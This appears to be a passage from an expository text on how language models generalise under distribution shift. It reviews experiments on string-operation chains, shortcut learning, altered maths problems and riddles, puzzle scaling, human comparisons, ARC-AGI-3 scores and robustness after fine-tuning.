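In the second row, the model had been trained on both operations, in both positions, but still could not rotate twice. A model trained only on rotate–move made this mistake when asked to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC, then wrote "move" as the remaining operation and answered HFCU. The correct answer is HUSP, because two rotations of 13 places cancel out, but nothing about HFCU itself shows that it is wrong.

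The last row has the opposite problem. Rotating and moving give the same result in either order, so a model that always rotates first gets the right answer to a move–rotate question but the wrong intermediate string. A test that scored only the answers would have counted this as successful generalisation.

Even the 0.01% in the table is probably luck. Zhao and colleagues traced the few correct answers in a similar test to strings like ANAN, for which rotating and moving both give NANA. Only 26 of the 456,976 strings (0.006%) have this property. This rounds to 0.01%, the score we would expect from a model that always moves after rotating.

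The training data did not penalise this behaviour. In the three training chains of the second row, only "move" follows an initial "rotate", so a model that ignores the second instruction whenever the first is "rotate" gets the same perfect training score as one that uses both. This is the same kind of underspecification as in the photographs where every cow stands on grass. When rotate–move is the only chain in training, a model can get a perfect training score without using either instruction.

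Zhao and colleagues also tried a third operation, which reverses the string. They trained on reverse–move, move–reverse and move–move, and tested on reverse–reverse. The models got every intermediate string right, but only 9.19% of the final answers. A model that always moved after reversing would get about 3.8% right by chance, because its answer is correct whenever the string's first and third letters match. The models may therefore have learned slightly more than this fixed habit.

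### New lengths, letters and noise

After training on four-letter strings, the models got no strings of two, three, five or six letters exactly right. Asked to rotate and then move IGLLQ, one answered TYYV instead of TYYDV. Every training answer had four letters, so always writing four letters was consistent with the training data. Zhao and colleagues found that the models did better on new lengths when the training text was packed so that its effective length varied. Similarly, models trained only on two-step chains failed on one-step chains, which ought to be easier.

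Another test used the letters A to M in training and N to Z afterwards. Exact match fell to zero, but this is hardly a fair test of rotation, because the network treats letters as arbitrary symbols with no alphabetical order. It had learned that A becomes N, but its training data did not show what N becomes. The test is fairer for the move operation, because a general rule for it would work on any symbols. More surprisingly, exact match also fell to zero on strings that put familiar letters in a new order.

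Accuracy fell more gradually when Zhao and colleagues added random noise to the prompt by inserting, deleting or replacing increasing numbers of symbols. Insertions reduced accuracy the most. The same kind of model can therefore degrade gradually under one shift and collapse under another.

A short program with the two operations written out would make none of the mistakes with new chains, lengths or letters. Its success would be a weak argument for constraint-based systems in general, because the programmer would have supplied the definitions that the network had to infer from examples.

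### Recovery from a few examples

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models, which means they trained them further on additional examples. Performance on a previously unseen kind of chain rose rapidly once that kind made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, or about 69 examples if the set had the usual 456,976 strings.

Zhao and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar cases. That seems too dismissive here. Sixty-nine examples cannot cover hundreds of thousands of strings, so the model must have generalised from them to many others. One explanation is that it could already carry out much of the transformation and only needed to learn when to do so. These models did very well when judged by how little new data they needed to recover.

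The models recovered less well from new orders of letters. Fine-tuning helped when the added strings were close to the test strings, but exact match stayed near its lowest level when the two sets differed by three edits. The answers and the intermediate strings improved at different times during fine-tuning, so a correct answer still did not guarantee correct intermediate strings.

### When a larger vocabulary removes the shortcut

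Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied the training data much more widely. Their networks completed patterns of arbitrary symbols. If the example is "pen cup cup" and the next pattern begins "hat sun", the answer is "sun", because the last item repeats the second (the ABB rule). If the example is "pen cup pen", the answer is "hat" (the ABA rule).

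Li and Webb then introduced a shortcut. In its strongest version, half of the vocabulary appeared only in role A during training and the other half only in role B. The third word of the example was then enough to identify the rule. A network could learn, separately for each word, whether to copy the last word of the prompt or the one before it. This works perfectly in training but always fails if the two halves of the vocabulary swap roles.

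This is roughly what happened with a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules. Networks trained without the bias did well, and those trained with complete bias failed once Li and Webb reversed the roles. With a larger vocabulary, the networks generalised to reversed roles at every level of bias, even though the shortcut still fitted the training data perfectly. This is probably because the shortcut requires a separate association for each word, while the rule "find the earlier word that matches the third" is as simple for 10,000 words as for 100.

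They also measured the average difference in the networks' internal activity between ABA and ABB examples, and added this difference at the third word while leaving the words unchanged. If the network represents the rule separately from the words, its answer should switch to the one the other rule gives. The flip rate, the share of prompts on which this happened, was 0% with 50 words, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 words and ten rules instead of two, it was 95%. The ten rules also used longer patterns, so the number of rules may not be the only cause of that increase.

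The network's design mattered much less. A plain network without attention, which transformers use to relate words to one another, had a flip rate of 100% and depended on vocabulary and bias in the same way, though it took about twice as many training steps.

A large vocabulary does not always prevent networks from learning a shortcut. In a second task, the networks had to remember which attribute went with which name. Complete role bias lowered the flip rate from 100% to 44%, even though the vocabulary had about 20,000 symbols. Flip rates also depended on how long the networks trained. Li and Webb took most of their measurements when a network first reached 95% accuracy. Networks with vocabularies of 50 and 100 had low flip rates at that point, but the rates rose sharply long after accuracy had stopped improving.

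### Did DataAlchemy reward a general rule?

DataAlchemy used a huge variety of strings but very few different chains of operations. Its main test of new combinations used two operations and three training chains. Given Li and Webb's results, we should expect a network to learn a shortcut under these conditions, so we can infer little from the failure on this test about what a network would learn from 50 operations.

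*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) comes closer to testing this directly. It also trained transformers from scratch to apply chains of functions step by step, but each chain had five functions and the training data contained between 30 and 100 different chains. The models handled 3,125 new chains almost perfectly. This was probably an easier shift than DataAlchemy's, because the functions always came in a fixed order. Variety alone was not enough, since an older type of recurrent network failed on the same data, and so did a transformer trained only on single functions.

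In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, on five string operations much like those in DataAlchemy. In each experiment, one operation appeared only in single-step examples, and the model then had to use it in longer chains. On nine-step chains it got between 67% and 87% right, depending on the operation left out. When the researchers trained the model to answer without writing the steps, it got less than 10% right.

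Pretraining alone cannot explain the difference from DataAlchemy. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, and on new combinations the exact-match rate was 8.52% for LLaMA3-8B and 0.01% for Qwen3-14B. The latter is a larger model from the same family as the one Liang and colleagues used. Zhao and colleagues trained each model for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, so it processed about 3 million examples of a very narrow task. Liang and colleagues used a training set of 5,000 examples, with more operations and several chain lengths. They also had the model copy out the remaining operations and the current string at every step. Without this record, accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%. Any of these differences might explain the gap, and neither study varied them all separately.

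Goedecke makes three other objections to the DataAlchemy study in his blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*. He argues that following a fixed recipe is computation, while reasoning requires choosing between approaches and backing out of wrong ones. He thinks a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about large ones. He also points out that Zhao and colleagues never compare their models with people, who also do badly outside their own fields.

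The objection about reasoning is a fair criticism of the paper's title, since the task gives the model no alternatives to consider. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that accuracy depends on how closely the test resembles the training data. A model that can't follow given steps in a new order has failed to generalise, even if the task doesn't count as reasoning.

In the current version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues weaken the objection about size by reporting the same pattern in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch. Li and Webb found a case where a smaller network did better. With a vocabulary of 50, a network of about half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy converged, while one with 86 million had a flip rate of 0% at that stage, perhaps because the larger network had enough capacity to learn the shortcut first. Zhao and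 colleagues concede that their artificial setting may miss much of the complexity of natural language, but they do not add a human comparison. That comparison would be useful, because a person who had seen only rotate–move examples might not guess what "rotate" twice meant either.

### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

DataAlchemy's length test used only one training length, so it could not show whether a transformer can learn a rule for all lengths from a range of short ones. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjecture that a transformer tends to extend a task to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language whose commands correspond to operations that transformers perform easily.

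One such program copies a string without repeated symbols by finding the symbol it last wrote in the original string and writing the one after it. If symbols repeat, that symbol may occur in several places, and the program cannot determine which one to continue from. As conjectured, transformers trained from scratch could copy strings longer than those in training when no symbol repeated, but not when symbols repeated. They also generalised to longer inputs in counting, but not in ordinary addition or parity (determining whether a string contains an odd number of ones).

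The best evidence for the conjecture comes from changing the format of a task. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues wrote the digits of a sum in reverse order and added markers to show which digits belong together. A short program can do addition in this format, and the transformers generalised to longer sums. The arithmetic was the same in both formats, so its difficulty cannot explain why transformers failed in the original one. The conjecture is only a rule of thumb. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result, but for an idealised training procedure.

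Even when a model has a rule that works at every length, small errors accumulate over a long chain of steps. Liang and colleagues prove that the expected loss on the final answer is at most Ck times the sum of the expected losses on the individual steps, where C is a constant and k is the number of tokens (pieces of text) written per step. The factor Ck does not grow with the number of steps, although the sum can. But C exceeds 2, so the factor is more than 40 for steps of 20 tokens, and the bound is informative only when the steps are almost perfect.

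Their measurements show a further problem. This table gives the percentage of chains that Qwen3-4B answered correctly.

| Chains in training | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 steps | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |

If each step failed independently and at the same rate in every chain, the model trained on single steps would get 0.918³, or about 77%, of nine-step chains right, and the model trained on three-step chains about 98%. They actually got 22% and 79%, so individual steps must be less reliable in longer chains. This makes sense, because the first step of a nine-step chain comes with a list of eight more operations, and the model has never seen a list that long. The bound assumes that the training steps resemble the test steps. Liang and colleagues allow for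 a mismatch by adding a term for each step that measures how much a predictor's loss can differ between training and test.

### From small models to frontier models

Experiments like these can establish that a training method sometimes produces a shortcut, and which change to the data removes it. They cannot measure how often a frontier model relies on shortcuts, because that depends on its training data, whose contents few outsiders know. Tests of pretrained models measure the failures directly, but researchers running them can't be certain what the models were trained on.

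Li and Webb's networks may also differ from large language models in their internal mechanisms. Earlier work on those models found components that infer an abstract rule from examples and others that apply it to new cases. The networks developed the first kind but applied the rule differently. Li and Webb also caution that large models may learn shortcuts and general rules in a different order because they train on mixed data and in several stages.

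If varied data favours general rules, a frontier model should have learned them for common operations, which appear in its training data in thousands of forms. Its examples of an obscure file format or a game with few written records may be as uniform as DataAlchemy's, which would make a shortcut more likely.

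## Altered test questions put to large language models

Researchers can rarely inspect a large model's training data, but they can alter its test questions. They take questions the model answers correctly, change details that should not affect the difficulty, such as names or numbers, and measure how much accuracy falls. A model that has learned a general method should do about as well as before, while one that relies on the original questions having appeared in its training data should do worse. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, call such losses robustness issues because the original performance looked adequate but was unstable.

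A fall in accuracy on altered questions can have causes other than reliance on learned patterns. The altered question may be ambiguous, or it may be harder, for example because its numbers are longer. Outsiders also don't know the training data, so they can't rule out that the altered question is at least as familiar to the model as the original.

A model's score can also drop because of how the questions were selected, even if their wording hasn't changed. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting any question right on any attempt. If we keep only the questions it got right the first time, its first score on them is 100%. On a second attempt, it will get about 90% of them right. A fair test therefore repeats the original questions alongside the altered ones.

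### New names and numbers

The best-known test of this kind uses GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. They reported lower accuracy on the variants across 25 models of the time, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) published a statistical critique, *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, within weeks of the paper's first version.

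The 5,000 new questions come from only 100 problems, and the baseline is a single answer to each original. If a model gets 80 of the 100 originals right, the standard error of that score is 4 percentage points, so a fall of several points could be due to chance. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. For each model, they estimated how much altering a question changes the odds of a correct answer, allowing for differences in difficulty between templates. The change was statistically significant for 8 of the 20.

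Eight significant results is well above the one false alarm we would expect from 20 tests at the 5% level. But all 20 models answered the same 100 problems, so if the new versions happened to be slightly harder, many models would show a drop together. Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions were harder in one way: their numbers tended to be larger. Once the analysis allowed for this, the change remained significant for only four models.

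Długosz and colleagues also changed the eight worked examples that precede each question. With the new examples, five of the eight affected models no longer showed a significant drop in any of four formats. Two of these formats asked for a short Python program, which an interpreter then ran, and the size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect in either. One small model, phi-2, had a significant drop in both prose formats but neither program format, so the cause was probably arithmetic. The researchers attribute the drop to memorised patterns in only two models, by ruling out other explanations. Their results weaken the original claim, but the other models may still have had a small drop, which 100 problems are too few to detect.

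*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) changed the numbers in GSM8K questions while trying to avoid large ones. In one original question, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and "half as many" in May, which makes 72. In the altered version, she sells clips to 30 friends and then "a fifth as many", which makes 36. A language model wrote a formula for each problem, and a program checked that the formula gave the original answer before using it to compute the new one. Further checks removed questions whose wording no longer matched the formula. Of the 1,885 questions that the strongest model, GPT-OSS, had answered correctly, 732 remained.

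The table compares the reported drops with a simple alternative, the difference from each model's accuracy on the 2,000 original questions.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Reported drop (points) | Drop from own baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.25% | 87.84% | 12.16 | 6.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 82.95% | 80.60% | 19.40 | 2.35 |
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.35% | 74.18% | 25.82 | 7.17 |

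The reported drops are too large because they are measured from 100% for every model, but only GPT-OSS had answered all the source questions correctly, and it may have got some of them right by luck. The last column probably understates the drops, since questions that GPT-OSS can answer are likely to be easier than average. GPT-OSS missed 115 of the 2,000 questions, so DeepSeek-R1, which got 1,659 right, must have answered between 1,544 and 1,659 of the other 1,885 correctly. If the 732 surviving questions are typical of those 1,885, DeepSeek-R1's true drop is between 1 and 7 points. The same calculation gives 6 to 12 points for Gemma4.

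Barker and colleagues also altered two collections of simpler problems, MAWPS and MultiArith. On MAWPS, DeepSeek-R1 answered 88.4% of the original questions correctly and 96.6% of the altered ones. The new numbers are unlikely to have helped. Selection explains part of the gain, and the two runs may also have used different settings or hardware. On MultiArith, DeepSeek-R1 took an average of 555 seconds per original question and 111 per altered one, although 96% of the source questions had survived. Running both versions under the same conditions would have shown whether the conditions caused these differences. The study is evidence that altering questions lowers accuracy by perhaps several points on GSM8K and by little or nothing on simpler problems.

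### An irrelevant clause

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a clause that was meant to be irrelevant to the answer, and this had a much larger effect. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post that repeats the test, reports that GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0% in the original study.

The original questions with added clauses were never public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for the post. On 945 usable questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. But many of the clauses were not clearly irrelevant. In a question about a basketball player's points, for example, the added clause mentioned that a review had changed three of his baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, so a careful reader might well subtract three points. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant, such as a remark that a worker took unpaid leave in February in a question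 about a later month. On these 117, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concludes that the original observations no longer describe current models. However, it tested the 2024 version of GPT-4o. If that version also handles clauses that are truly irrelevant, ambiguity may have caused much of the original drop in accuracy, and later progress isn't needed to explain the newer results.

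The filter is the weak point because language models may share a tendency to treat irrelevant facts as relevant. If they do, a language model acting as auditor will call those facts ambiguous, and the filter will remove the questions that expose the tendency. The two auditing models also agreed only weakly about which clauses to keep (one kept 12% and the other 36%), although the drop was near zero under both. Human auditors would be a better check. Still, 117 questions are enough to rule out a drop of around 30 points on the clauses that passed.

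### A family puzzle with different numbers

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) gave language models a problem that most people can solve in their heads. One version begins "Alice has 4 sisters and she also has 1 brother" and asks how many sisters the brother has. The answer is 5, because Alice is also his sister. In another version, "Alice has 4 brothers and she also has 1 sister", so the answer is 2. In 60 attempts at each version, GPT-4 was almost always wrong on the first and almost always right on the second, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

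The two versions are equally difficult in the ordinary sense, since both require adding one to the number of sisters. Nezhurina and colleagues also asked how many girls there are in the family, which requires the same addition, and how many brothers Alice's sister has. The models handled both questions. They could therefore add and follow simple family relations, but they often failed to count Alice among her brother's sisters.

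The four main versions differ both in their numbers and in whether brothers or sisters come first, so we can't tell which change affected GPT-4's accuracy. Neither should matter to a solver with a general method. Correct answers from the larger models usually came with correct reasoning, so Nezhurina and colleagues do not conclude that the models cannot reason at all. How often the models produced a correct answer with correct reasoning depended heavily on the version.

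The failures were also hard to notice. Ordinary language models gave plausible explanations for wrong answers and often repeated those answers when asked to check. Asking several times and taking the most common answer did not help on the versions where the models did worst, because that answer was wrong. A tiny shift caused large failures without warning, which is the opposite of graceful degradation.

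*Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (2026), the journal version of the study, reports that reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, did clearly better than ordinary models. Their performance still fluctuated strongly between equally difficult versions. The reasoning models it names, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, date from 2024 and early 2025, so these results are not evidence about the models of late 2026.

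### Riddles with the trick removed

A memorised method remains useful when only the names or numbers in a question change. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) instead made memorised answers wrong by altering a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles so that the plain answer became correct. For example, the answer to "What do you call a fly without wings?" is "a walk", but the answer to the altered version, "What do you call a fly with wings?", is "a fly".

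Nine language models each answered every question ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each. The table shows the averages and the results for four of the models. The second column gives the share of the 30 original riddles that a model could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

| | Riddles recalled | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
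| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Average of nine models | | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from treating the riddles as if they still contained a trick. Similarly, the small DataAlchemy models continued with a familiar operation when the prompt named a different one.

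This study is more informative than most because its recall test gives some evidence about the training data. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more often it answered the original correctly and the less often it answered the altered version correctly. This is what we would expect if the models sometimes retrieve an answer because a question resembles one they remember. But recall does not make the mistake inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered the same share of riddles, yet their scores on the altered versions differ by more than 50 points.

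None of the nine models used an extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The results therefore do not show how the same models would answer with time to reconsider. This is a serious gap, because reasoning helped considerably on the Alice problem.

The comparison with people is also uneven. Each person saw three original and three altered riddles in random order, so they could notice that some had no trick. The models got each question in a separate conversation, and someone who hears a single riddle-like question has good reason to expect a trick. A fairer test would give the models the same six questions one after another in a single conversation. Fascendini and colleagues accept that expecting a trick may be statistically rational, but they argue that a flexible reasoner would still check whether the question has one.

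### Puzzles of growing size

In the tests described so far, the researchers tried to keep the difficulty constant. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately increased it, using puzzles whose rules stay the same as they grow. These included the Tower of Hanoi and a river-crossing puzzle in which a small boat ferries pairs of people across, with restrictions on who may be left together. According to Rahman and Mishra's summary in *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025), ordinary models did better on the easiest puzzles, reasoning models did better on those of medium difficulty, and both failed on the hardest. Rahman and Mishra find the failure on the Tower of Hanoi particularly surprising, because a fixed strategy solves it at any size.

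Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that much of the collapse came from the test's design. The models had to write out every move, and the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, so the list eventually becomes longer than a model can produce. Some of the river crossings were also impossible, because a boat that holds three cannot get six or more pairs across, but the scoring counted these cases as failures. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in a preliminary test.

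The objection is correct that unsolvable crossings should not count, but it does not explain the failures on smaller ones. Shojaee and colleagues report that a reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the three-pair crossing, which can be solved in 11 moves, although it could solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. A likely reason is that Tower of Hanoi solutions are much more common in training text.

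Output limits explain less of the collapse than Lawsen's reply suggests. If a move takes about ten tokens and the model writes each move twice, once while reasoning and once in its answer, the ten-disk puzzle, with 1,023 moves, needs about 20,000 tokens. The models had up to 64,000 but were already failing at that size. Accumulated errors are another possible cause, since a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete all 1,023 correctly only about 36% of the time.

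Asking a model for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi tests whether it knows the procedure, separately from whether it can carry it out. A model that writes a correct program has a rule for every number of disks, even if, much like a person, it can't follow that rule by hand for a thousand steps. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the model may only be recalling it, and a correct answer doesn't show that the model could devise a rule for an unfamiliar puzzle.

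Whether a test should let models run programs depends on what the test is for. Rahman and Mishra forbade programs in a follow-up experiment with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. There are at most 7,680 ways to arrange the numbers, operations and brackets, so a program can try them all. Without programs, the reasoning models of mid-2025 still had difficulty searching efficiently. Such a test measures what a model can do unaided. A test of how a system will perform in use should allow code if the system's users do, just as a test of a language model joined to a solver should include the solver.

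### Whether people fail on variants too

Some researchers conclude from results like these that language models only match patterns. This conclusion depends on the assumption that a system that really reasons would not make mistakes because of irrelevant changes. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested that assumption on people. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios, each with a blank to fill from two options.

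In one scenario, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. People had to choose whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, and 79% correctly chose "colder". When the scenario had stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% chose "colder". Changes of this kind also affected language models' answers, and the models tended to do worse on the categories of scenario that people found hard. The correlation across categories was 0.89 for Gemma-4-12b, the model whose answers best fitted the human data.

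People averaged 71% on the main set of scenarios. Inattention does not seem to explain their errors, because a second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again. Some of the effects were small, though. For example, people averaged 64% on compass directions when the landmark was distant, such as a city, and 58% when it was nearby, such as a painting.

If failing on variants showed that a system only matches patterns, it would show the same of most people. Studdiford and Lupyan accept a version of this. They think that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, and that this is sensible in situations where the details usually matter. They object to the idea that pattern matching is an inferior substitute for reasoning, but they don't deny that sensitivity to content is a sign of pattern matching.

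Their evidence about mechanisms comes from the models alone. They looked at attention heads, the components of a transformer that pass information between words, and sorted them by whether their effect on the answer depended more on the relation in a scenario, such as north or south, or on its content, such as a painting or a mountain. Switching off the heads most sensitive to content made the model's answers much less like people's. Switching off those most sensitive to the relation had less effect than switching off heads at random. The models therefore contained information about abstract relations, which counts against the word "only", but their resemblance to people depended mostly on the heads sensitive to content.

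This does not show that human brains work in the same way. Two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons, just as two predictors can agree on every training example but work differently internally. In the stew scenario, a reader may also reasonably assume that the writer mentioned the stove because it matters, and that the stew is somehow being heated. Defenders of the models say the same about the irrelevant clauses in maths problems, and if this explanation excuses people's mistakes, it should also excuse the models'.

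The likeness between people and models also has limits. The strongest models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 at 90% and GPT-5.2 at 87%, did better than people, and their answers resembled people's less. On the altered riddles, models and people erred in opposite directions. The human results are a good reason to reject the general inference that a system that fails on variants is merely matching patterns. But people who rely on a model need to know where it will fail, and the human results give no reason to expect it to fail where a person would.

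### Tasks designed to be new

Researchers can also get around the problem of unknown training data by inventing tasks unlike anything in it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July, the foundation reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5.

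In September it reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, from tests that differed only in the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, so only this score is suitable for comparison with other models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the record of earlier moves. The 37-point gap suggests that many of Astra's failures with the standard harness came from trouble handling a long record of play, and fewer from an inability to work out the rules.

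The rise from under 1% to 62.7% in six months is strong evidence that the March score was not a lasting limit of language models. It is weaker evidence about how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks, because once the test was public, developers knew what kind of task it contained and could train models on similar games. The games used for scoring might still be new to a model trained this way, but the format would be familiar, so the shift between training and test would be smaller in September than in March.

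Success after such training would still be generalisation, in the same sense as when networks trained on many chains of functions handle new chains, but it might extend only to new games of a known kind. Testing whether it extends further would require a model's score on a format that appeared only after its training had ended. The March result was such a test for the models of that time, and they did very badly. Astra's September scores are not such a test, because the format was six months old by then.

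## Language models on new users, periods and domains

Distribution shift also occurs without anyone altering a question. A chatbot trained on last year's messages has to answer this year's, and a classifier built for book reviews may have to handle complaints about washing machines. These natural shifts are closer to real use than altered questions are, but they are harder to interpret because topic, style and difficulty may all change together.

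### Accuracy along a line

Models that do better on in-distribution test cases usually do better after a natural shift too. Researchers use this relationship to measure effective robustness. They train many models on the same source, plot each one's accuracy on shifted cases against its in-distribution accuracy, and fit a line. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the relationship tends to be straight only on a stretched scale. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) uses the probit scale, which converts each accuracy to a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose a shift lowers the score of ordinary models by 1, and consider three invented models.

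| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Predicted accuracy under shift | Actual accuracy under shift | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| B | 97.7% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0 |
| C | 93.3% | 69.1% | 75.0% | 5.9 |

Model A loses 34 points and model B loses 14, and both score exactly what their ordinary accuracy predicts. Model C loses 18 points, more than B, but it is the only one of the three with any effective robustness, because it scores higher than its ordinary accuracy predicts.

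Miller and colleagues' experiments covered more than 3,000 models, all on image tasks. In one, models learned to classify satellite photographs from 2002 to 2013 and were tested on photographs from 2016 to 2018. Each model's score was its accuracy in the region where it did worst. Among 162 models, a line relating accuracy on the original distribution to accuracy on the shifted one accounted for 98% of the variation in the latter. Old methods, such as comparing a picture with the most similar ones in the training set, followed the same lines as modern neural networks. Training for longer or on more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

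This is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which of 50 copies of an image classifier would be most accurate on pixelated ones. Those copies were within a fraction of a percentage point of each other on ordinary photographs, while Miller and colleagues compared models over a much wider range of accuracy. A line can fit very well over a wide range without reliably predicting which of two nearly equal models will do better after the shift.

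For some shifts, there is hardly any linear relationship between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the new data. When models had to find tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital, those with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. A hospital that chose its tumour detector by in-distribution accuracy alone could therefore get one that does no better than chance on its own slides. The correlation was also weak for some artificial corruptions, such as random noise. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, the linear relationship was different for models pre-trained on another image collection than for those trained from scratch, although on the satellite photographs it was the same for both.

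### Text from other sources

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, looked for similar relationships in language tasks. They considered the shifts in earlier tests too mild to be informative, so they built BOSS, a collection of 20 datasets covering five tasks. The tasks are judging sentiment, detecting toxic text, recognising names, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and deciding whether one statement follows from another (natural language inference). Each task has one large dataset for training and three from other sources. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), the training set for sentiment consists of Amazon reviews, and one of the other three datasets, DynaSent, contains sentences chosen because models tend to misclassify them. Some of the shifts in BOSS are therefore partly adversarial.

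In-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift were related in three ways. Some pairs of datasets gave a straight line. Others gave a curve, so the same gain in in-distribution accuracy came with a larger gain under shift at some stages than at others. The rest gave a V, in which accuracy under shift fell at first as in-distribution accuracy rose, then recovered. We would expect a V if a model learned a shortcut early in training and a more general rule later. In that case, stopping at the bottom of the V would give the impression that training reduces robustness.

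Yuan and colleagues also compared small models fine-tuned for each task with five large language models of the time. Small models with plenty of training examples were clearly better on in-distribution cases, while large models given a few examples in the prompt did better on shifted ones. This doesn't establish that the large models resist shift better, because they hadn't been fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, so text from another source wasn't a shift from data they had specialised in.

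### What fine-tuning costs

We can avoid this problem by testing the same model before and after fine-tuning. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) does this for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "a woman is playing the violin on a stage" implies that she is making music, rules out that she is asleep, and leaves open whether she is famous. The researchers fine-tuned commercial models on 10,000 examples from SNLI, a standard collection of such sentence pairs, and tested them on eleven other datasets. They classed a dataset as harder if their baseline, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, got less than 70% of it right.

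| | SNLI | Six harder sets | Five easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini after | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash before fine-tuning | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash after | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

After fine-tuning, Gemini gained 10 points on SNLI and improved slightly on the easier sets, but lost 11 points on the harder ones. The difficulty of the sets can't explain the losses, since each model was tested on the same sets before and after fine-tuning. How the sets were sorted may exaggerate GPT-4o-mini's loss, because a set was more likely to count as hard if fine-tuning lowered scores on it. This is a less convincing explanation for Gemini's loss, which is twice as large.

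Concept shift may explain part of the loss. Whether one statement follows from another is often a matter of judgement, and a model fine-tuned on SNLI learns the standard that SNLI's annotators used. One of the harder sets consists of conclusions that a text only implies, labelled as following from it. A model that has learned a stricter standard would get these wrong even if it correctly identified what the text implies.

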